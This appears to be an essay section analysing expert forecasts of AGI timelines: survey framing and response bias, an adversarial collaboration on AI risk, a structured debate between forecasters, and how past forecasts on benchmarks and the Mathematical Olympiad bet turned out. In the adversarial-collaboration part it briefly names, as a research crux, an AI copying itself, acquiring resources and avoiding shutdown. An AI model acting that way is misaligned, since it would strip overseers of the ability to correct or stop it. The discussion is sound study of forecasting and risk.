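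AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that before answering the occupation question, researchers had to estimate dates for several specific jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This draws attention to the hardest cases, whereas "every task" may make an AI researcher think of benchmark tasks. Each researcher saw only one version, so nobody directly contradicted themselves.

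The format of the answer also affects forecasts. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some people gave the chance that a milestone would arrive by given years, and others gave the year when its chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition.

To combine the forecasts, AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. The result can be a date that few individuals believe in. Suppose that slightly under half of a group is certain that AGI will arrive around 2035, while everyone else is certain that it will arrive around 2100. The average probability stays just under 50% for 65 years, so the combined median is about 2100. If a few people change their answer from 2100 to 2035, the median falls to about 2035. Real answers are more spread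 out, but AI Impacts found that researchers disagreed a great deal.

For this reason, Tom Adamczewski recommends reporting a range instead of a median. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, he combined the answers to both versions of the question in the 2023 survey and got a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and 80% by 2103. This range is a fairer summary of the survey than 2047 alone, which comes from the version that produced earlier dates. But combining the answers doesn't show which version people understood better.

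A 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute had a different wording problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked experts what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and a reader objected that the two are different. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and that otherwise nobody will, but the first expert sees no chance of a majority choosing it.

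### Who answers

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its 2024 survey and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. Most of the groups that AI Impacts compared that year responded at similar rates, but the views on AGI of the 85% who did not respond are unknown.

Even a modest difference in willingness to answer could have a large effect on a survey's results. Suppose that 30% of researchers expect AGI within ten years and are twice as likely as the others to complete a survey about it. They would then make up 46% of respondents. Surveys could also underrepresent researchers who expect AGI soon, if people at the busiest AI companies have less time to answer.

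AI Impacts thinks its survey sample probably includes too few researchers from leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues it uses to find participants. Those researchers see unreleased models, which gives them better information, but they have careers and shares that depend on AI's success. Including more of them would probably make the median forecast earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

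Part of the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 may also have come from a change in who received the survey. In 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at either of two venues, and in 2023 it used six venues. It used the same six for the 2024 survey, so that survey's five-year drop is easier to interpret.

A much smaller poll gave very different results. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% expected it in three to five years.

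Among the same researchers, 52% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought it already existed or would within five years. At least 18% therefore held both views, presumably because they expect the breakthrough soon. So some researchers who believe current methods are insufficient still have short timelines, although people often give that belief as a reason for long ones.

A poll of 103 people can't show what researchers in general believe, and this one's easier definition of AGI would produce earlier dates even from the same people. But it does show a difficulty with the institute's question, which depends on when most experts will *agree* that AGI exists. If a fifth of researchers say it already does while others expect to wait decades, that agreement could come long after the first AGI.

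*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes long interviews with 25 researchers, chosen from both leading companies and universities to cover a range of views. That is too few people to show how common each view is, but interviews can record people's reasons, which a questionnaire with three numbers per person leaves out.

### Two months of argument about AI risk

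In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100, rather than the date of AGI. The study is still relevant to timelines because the speed of AI progress was part of the disagreement.

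The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about this risk and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were specialists. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this work, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

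| Median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said that the small changes in their forecasts had nothing to do with the other side's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues also found moderate evidence against the simplest explanations for why the forecasts changed so little, such as low effort or a failure to understand the opposing view.

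Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change the participants' minds, and focused on those that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 1 of the 20 percentage points between the groups.

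This is less surprising given that the same evidence can move both groups in the same direction. Suppose that the concerned group's forecast would rise from 20% to 26% if METR found such an ability and fall to 14% if it didn't, while the sceptics' would rise from 0.12% to 0.8% or fall to 0.04%. A positive finding would then widen the gap from about 20 points to about 25, while a negative one would narrow it to about 14. For the groups to converge, the answer to a crux has to surprise one of them much more than the other.

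The groups would also learn most from the answers to different questions. For the concerned participants, these were mostly about research on making AI systems safe, while for the sceptics they were about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics generally distrusted such arguments, but were willing to change their minds after a demonstration. The groups therefore disagree about what counts as good evidence, and further facts about AI will not necessarily settle that disagreement.

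Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But they disagreed widely about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

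Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this to different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants thought of the arrival of more intelligent species, and of the many large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. The two groups had chosen different reference classes, and eight weeks of debate about AI gave neither group a strong reason to switch.

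The participants' numbers can't be generalised to experts or superforecasters as a whole, because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly. The finding about near-term cruxes also depends on which questions this small group thought of. Still, the study is good evidence that long timelines and low estimates of risk do not always come from ignorance of the opposing arguments.

### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil compare assumptions

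In 2023, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil spent three hours comparing their forecasts in writing. Oliver Habryka organised the conversation and published it as *AI Timelines*. Their median forecasts were decades apart, even though all three had already spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject and had agreed to forecast the same milestone, AI able to replace people in 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote.

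| Forecaster | Median time until the milestone | Approximate year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI | 4 years | 2027 |
| Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy | 13 years | 2037 |
| Erdil, then at Epoch | 40 years | 2065 |

All three took the method of Cotra's biological anchors report seriously, but Kokotajlo expected AGI to need much less computation than the report had estimated. He thought developers could train a model mostly on very short tasks and add a small number of long ones. His example was 100 trillion predictions of the next moment plus 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about twelve days) each. If each prediction covers one second, adding the long tasks only doubles the total experience. Making every example a million seconds long would require a million times as much experience as the short predictions alone, and effective compute would take almost six years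 to grow that much at Epoch's rate.

By then Cotra mostly agreed with Kokotajlo about this, but she expected more obstacles. Language models were poor at learning unfamiliar things from a prompt and behaved erratically in unusual situations. She thought developers could work around both problems with larger models and a lot of tedious engineering. Kokotajlo admitted that he too had expected companies to turn language models into products sooner, but he thought this justified only a few extra years, because companies could use a rough tool internally long before it was ready for customers.

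A few years' delay mattered more in Cotra's forecast than in his. Companies could still increase training runs quickly by spending more on existing chips. She thought that within three or four years they would be spending tens of billions of dollars on a single run, and further growth would require new factories and data centres. She gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace the remote workers before then. Otherwise, progress would continue more slowly, so a moderate difference in the computation required could move the date by many years.

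Erdil's disagreement was more general. He gave only a 50% chance that in thirty years he would think the computation-based approach had captured most of what mattered. If it had, he would agree with Cotra about remote jobs. If not, he saw no other clear route to AGI, so his forecast was much longer. Giving her forecast half the weight added only 25 percentage points to his probability of reaching the milestone by 2037. He gave a one in three chance that it would take more than 75 years.

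Erdil said he trusted his own reasoning less than the others trusted theirs, especially when an argument led to an extraordinary conclusion. Kokotajlo thought that building models and debating them was a better guide than distrusting a conclusion because it sounds wild. Both positions are reasonable in moderation. Allowing for an unknown mistake should widen the range of a forecast, but Erdil also had to estimate how long AGI would take if the model was wrong, and he said he based his median on intuition.

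The three also disagreed about whether to adjust forecasts for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Erdil wanted to multiply a forecast to allow for unexpected delays. Kokotajlo replied that this makes sense for a plan made of imagined steps, like the one for Kahneman's curriculum, but not for a trend such as growth in computing power. He is right that a measured trend already includes past delays. But a forecaster still has to judge how far the trend must go before AI can replace remote workers, and can easily overlook obstacles in making that judgment.

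### Different priors, similar updates

Near the end of the conversation, Kokotajlo described a series of events that would lead to AGI in 2026. Each forecaster then said how likely AGI by 2027 would seem after each stage, if everything up to that point had happened.

| Stage in Kokotajlo's scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model can also operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
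| Mid-2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a larger model plays some games decently at the first attempt | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Mid-2025: millions use it like a colleague; AI researchers are twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Mid-2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

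Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil would treat the first four events as evidence of fairly similar strength, so they disagreed mostly about their starting probabilities. The events raise Cotra's odds from 1:4 to 3:1, a factor of 12, while Kokotajlo's rise by a factor of 9 and Erdil's by about 7. Odds give a better comparison than percentage points, which make the reactions seem very different because Cotra's probability rises by 55 points and Erdil's by only 24.

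The comparison is rough because Kokotajlo had written the scenario quickly, and the others complained that its stages were vague. Their starting points also included their interpretation of everything AI had done by 2023. Still, the comparison suggests that forecasters with very different dates can agree on what would be impressive. Cotra pointed out that the difference between her and Kokotajlo was small when expressed as a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 is enough to raise her 25% for his scenario to his 50%.

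The fifth stage multiplies Erdil's odds by more than 40 but the other two forecasters' by only about 2. Erdil explained that he could hardly imagine an AI doing almost all the work of an AI company unless it was already AGI. If an AI could do the research but not the company's other work, he might not shorten his forecast at all. Cotra found such an AI quite plausible. She compared it to a grizzly bear, which is excellent at catching salmon because evolution gave it the right instincts, and she expected training to give AI similar instincts for programming.

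This made learning in unfamiliar situations an important crux. Cotra asked Erdil to imagine an AI that had trained on platform and adventure games and then learned a first-person shooter, a genre it had never seen, within about an hour. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would bring him substantially closer to her view, and Cotra would have moved towards Kokotajlo's dates. Kokotajlo didn't think AI needed this ability to speed up research, so its absence would not have reassured him much.

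### What changed their minds afterwards

The gap remained after the conversation but narrowed with later results. In early 2025, Cotra added a comment saying that her timelines had become much shorter, mainly because agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks lasting a few hours. Around the time of the conversation, she had started a programme to fund new tests for agents and guessed that models would master them in two to three years. By the time of her comment, it looked more like one to one and a half years. She was also more confident that the test scores were meaningful because people she knew were getting real value from agents.

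Erdil now expects full automation around 2040, while Kokotajlo and his colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. These milestones differ, so the remaining gap is hard to measure, but it is much smaller than in 2023, when Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts were 36 years apart.

Some of the convergence comes from forecasters listening to one another. In the same comment, Cotra wrote that she now deferred heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt and engineers at METR and Redwood Research, who understood the arguments as well as she did and used the latest AI systems more. Greenblatt had placed his forecast about halfway between the ones she and Kokotajlo gave in the original conversation. Her decision was sensible, but anyone who now treats her forecast and Greenblatt's as independent is partly counting the same judgement twice.

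## How past forecasts have turned out

One way to decide which forecasters to believe is to check how their earlier forecasts turned out. Hardly any serious forecasts of AGI can be checked yet, so the record consists mostly of forecasts about test scores, company revenue and individual achievements such as a medal in a mathematics contest. In these areas, forecasters have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it.

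### Researchers' milestones

The 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers also asked when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the median answers several years later. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the researchers expected and six were late. The median answer for writing a good high school history essay was 2023, which he judged correct. The only result outside the researchers' 90% ranges was that AI still couldn't beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds.

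When AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022, the researchers did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than their median forecasts, and they had given eight of these less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and reached five milestones that the researchers had thought were four to ten years away.

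Alexander suspects that many people answer such questions with a delay that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. If so, a typical forecast date would have moved six years later between the two surveys, rather than staying the same as it would if the researchers had kept to their original dates. The median change was three years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 forecasts did well partly by luck, because "about six years" happened to be right then and was badly wrong in 2022.

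No milestone in the second survey arrived late, but this is weak evidence that the researchers underestimated AI. The earliest median date was 2024, so hardly any forecast could have proved too optimistic by the time Alexander graded them. Grading forecasts before they are all due overstates the share that were too pessimistic, because early arrivals can be counted before late ones. The poker answer and the results outside the 90% ranges are better evidence.

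Their largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016 their median date for AI to prove theorems good enough for a top journal was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium problems was about 2054. In autumn 2026, AI models produced proofs for two of those problems, one under a mathematician's guidance.

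### Contests on benchmarks

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on several tests, including MATH, a set of competition math problems. The best score on MATH was then about 7%. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected it to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50.3%.

The model Minerva set that record on the day the forecasts came due. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked far more accurate, so this one score is weak evidence of their skill. But they also underestimated the result on MMLU, expecting 57.1% when it was 67.5%. Both results fell outside their 90% ranges. Progress was slower than they expected on only one of the four tests, which measured whether image classifiers could resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

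In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared his own forecasts of the next year's results with those of several groups. The best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so he was close on both. Metaculus did slightly better, while the MMLU result again fell far outside the Hypermind forecasters' range. Steinhardt also reviewed his published reasons and found that he had named most of the sources of improvement but forgotten that larger models would train on more data.

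Some people simply had better information. One participant declined to forecast MMLU because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to come due. This table shows the probability each group gave to what happened in AI.

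| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters were also more sceptical about climate technology, and this made their forecasts more accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the specialists expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Expecting slow change seems to help forecasters with most technologies but to have made them worse at predicting AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical member beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, though the median of many people's forecasts was more accurate than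 most individuals' forecasts.

### AlphaGo, GPT-3 and a bet on the Olympiad

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whose view of AI better fit past events. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, with large effects on the economy before AI surpassed people. Yudkowsky expected the world to look mostly ordinary until a sudden change. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised people who believed in gradual progress. Christiano answered that AlphaGo had not surprised him at all, and that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's.

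Nobody can tell from the record whether believers in smooth progress or believers in sudden jumps were right, because neither side had published precise forecasts of these systems. Both sides can also cite the same model as evidence, one pointing to its prediction error and the other to its abilities. In the discussion of Christiano's offer to bet, Gwern again argued that nobody could have foreseen GPT-3's abilities from the smooth fall in prediction error. Others replied that error and scores on particular tasks usually improve together, with a few exceptions such as arithmetic.

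Christiano wanted to stop arguing from hindsight and suggested comparing the probabilities that he and Yudkowsky gave to future events. For example, if Yudkowsky gave each of five surprising events a 20% chance, Christiano gave each 5%, and none happened, the likelihood ratio in Christiano's favour would be (0.95 / 0.80)⁵, or about 2.4. But they struggled to find events to bet on, because both would forecast the next few years mostly by extending existing trends.

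Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found that they disagreed about how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano first put the chance at about 1% for 2024, then at less than 4% by the end of 2025. After looking through ten years of problems, he decided they were easier for a machine than he had remembered and doubled his estimate to 8%. Metaculus also gave about 8%, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

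In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote down beforehand what he would conclude if an AI won a gold medal. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky would also earn "1 bit of epistemic credit", a likelihood ratio of 2, because his 16% forecast of a gold medal was twice Christiano's 8%. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

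In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to the company's statement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), the model worked under the rules for human contestants, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. A prediction market on the bet later resolved to "yes", and Christiano agreed.

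Yudkowsky won, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely, unless his true figure was far above the 16% he gave as a minimum. Christiano had warned that the bet mostly compared two people's intuitions, formed in a few hours, about a field he had never worked in. The bet also didn't test whether progress is smooth, because there was almost no earlier trend in this kind of mathematics to extend. The result is a reason to take Yudkowsky's guesses about AI somewhat more seriously, and a stronger reason for anyone who had put the chance at 8% to shorten their timelines, as Christiano had said he would.

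### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest website asked its readers to forecast that year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of the 421 people who answered. They were an unusual group, as half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
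|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

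The forecasters predicted test scores well, but the companies' revenue was almost twice what they had expected. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure for revenue, which may explain the error, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only about $19 billion.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath combines early answers that were mostly too low with later ones from people who reacted slightly too strongly to a new result. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 25% shortly before the survey closed, when some respondents had already answered. Epoch AI found that the median forecast before this news was around 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was around 10% above it.

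Todd reviewed a later set of forecasts in October 2026, including the ones he had made himself as a member of an expert panel.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
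| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of all frontier AI companies | Todd: $225 billion | Not yet known, perhaps lower |

Todd had expected higher scores on both benchmarks than most of the panel did, but his forecasts were still far too low. In his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. He blames his errors partly on not knowing in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the old one, but the fast trend continued.

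Todd graded himself and chose which forecasts to discuss. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so finding that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress supports his own view. He also graded most of the forecasts before their deadline, which favours the same conclusion, because a score can pass a low forecast by July but a high forecast can't be proved wrong until December. Still, he reports his misses, and a forecast of 32% was far too low for a result of 94%, however he chose the questions.

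Earlier results were more mixed. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 questions that forecasters had answered since 2019. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices. Overall, their forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress. However, some of the questions had little to do with AI, such as those about the power of the world's top supercomputers, many of which mainly run scientific simulations.

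### Forecasts that were too fast

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it to take six to eighteen, or one to three times as long as they say. In 2025, Dario Amodei thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years. Applying Todd's correction gives a range of 2027 to 2034. However, the correction is based on short-term promises, and the error could be much larger for a goal that depends on solving several open problems.

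One of those problems is learning on the job. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted that it would be solved in a satisfying way during 2026, but in November Dwarkesh Patel still counted it among the abilities AI lacked.

Forecasters who expected fast progress have been wrong about self-driving cars for longer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) says he was reacting to widespread hype, including incorrect claims that truck drivers' jobs, or even all manual jobs, were about to disappear. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, he still considers it an open question whether self-driving cars in the United States will succeed or companies will abandon them, and thinks the answer depends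 on how often people have to intervene.

Yudkowsky also guessed, very tentatively, that AGI would kill everyone before self-driving cars became a commercial product. Driverless taxis have since carried passengers in several American cities, so he was wrong unless he meant cars that can drive anywhere.

Brooks was too pessimistic about investment. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes his warning that a new "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, might be just around the corner. Spending on AI has multiplied since then.

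Brooks's record is also hard to compare with that of people who give probabilities. *Rodney Brooks Prediction Scorecard for 2023* (2023) lists the three labels he uses: an event will happen by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime (not before 2050). A forecast of "no earlier than 2035" is right every year until then if the event hasn't happened, and it is still right if the event happens in 2036, even if the forecaster expected it in 2080. In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky complained about sceptics who say that something will not happen for ten years and are right for most of that time, but would say the same two years before it happens. He doubted that anyone could reliably rule out an AI result more than about two years ahead.

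The AI Futures Project has also graded its scenario *AI 2027*. According to Todd, the group's August 2026 update estimated that events had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. *AI 2027* has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70 to 90% of that speed, it would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028.

This average combines errors in both directions. For example, the leading company in the story has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, whereas Anthropic's was about $65 billion. A moderate delay also fits the authors' beliefs at the time, since their median dates were later than the story's.

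### What caution got right

Forecasters who expected little change in economic growth or total employment by 2026 were right. But most people with short timelines expected the same, including Todd, who had written that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. The result therefore counts only against people who expected mass unemployment by now.

Researchers in 2016 got the order of AI milestones wrong as well as the dates. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but Ege Erdil, writing ten years later, expects robots to do it at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. They were also decades too pessimistic about mathematics. For the 2022 survey, Alexander calculated a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to reach the milestones and the order in which it did.

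Forecasters who think AGI must wait for a particular missing ability, such as reliable robotics or learning on the job, need to know which problems are hard. In 2022, AI researchers judged this only slightly better than chance, which is a reason to doubt timelines that depend on such judgments.

### From test scores to the date of AGI

The specialists in the 2022 tournament gave all four AI results a higher probability than the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65. If the questions were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now consider the specialists' view of AI about 65 times as likely to be right as the superforecasters'. But language models' abilities improved together, so anyone who underestimated them would miss several questions at once. If the four results count as only one piece of evidence, the ratio is about 2.5.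 The same caution applies to Todd's list and to the AI Digest survey, where models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

A model can also score well on a test without having the ability the test was supposed to measure. By the end of 2025, the best score on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, was higher than that of the human experts. A few months later, OpenAI's agents still failed about three-quarters of the real research tasks that take people two to four hours. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems, like METR's other tasks, are tidier than real work. On FrontierMath, a model can sometimes guess the right answer from an informal argument without being able to prove it.

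For these reasons, two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In 2025, Eli Lifland and Erdil disagreed mostly about how much benchmark scores mean, rather than how fast they would rise. Among the AI Digest forecasters, those who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted AI research benchmarks slightly more accurately than those who expected them by 2030, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be chance.

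The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a similar link between accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100, and found practically none. Its test covered only 38 questions, many unrelated to AI, so it could have missed a weak link.

One of the tournament's unresolved questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, is closer to the real dispute. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in the specialists' favour. If he doesn't, it will be only 1.09 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour, which is weaker evidence than any of the four AI results that have already favoured the specialists.
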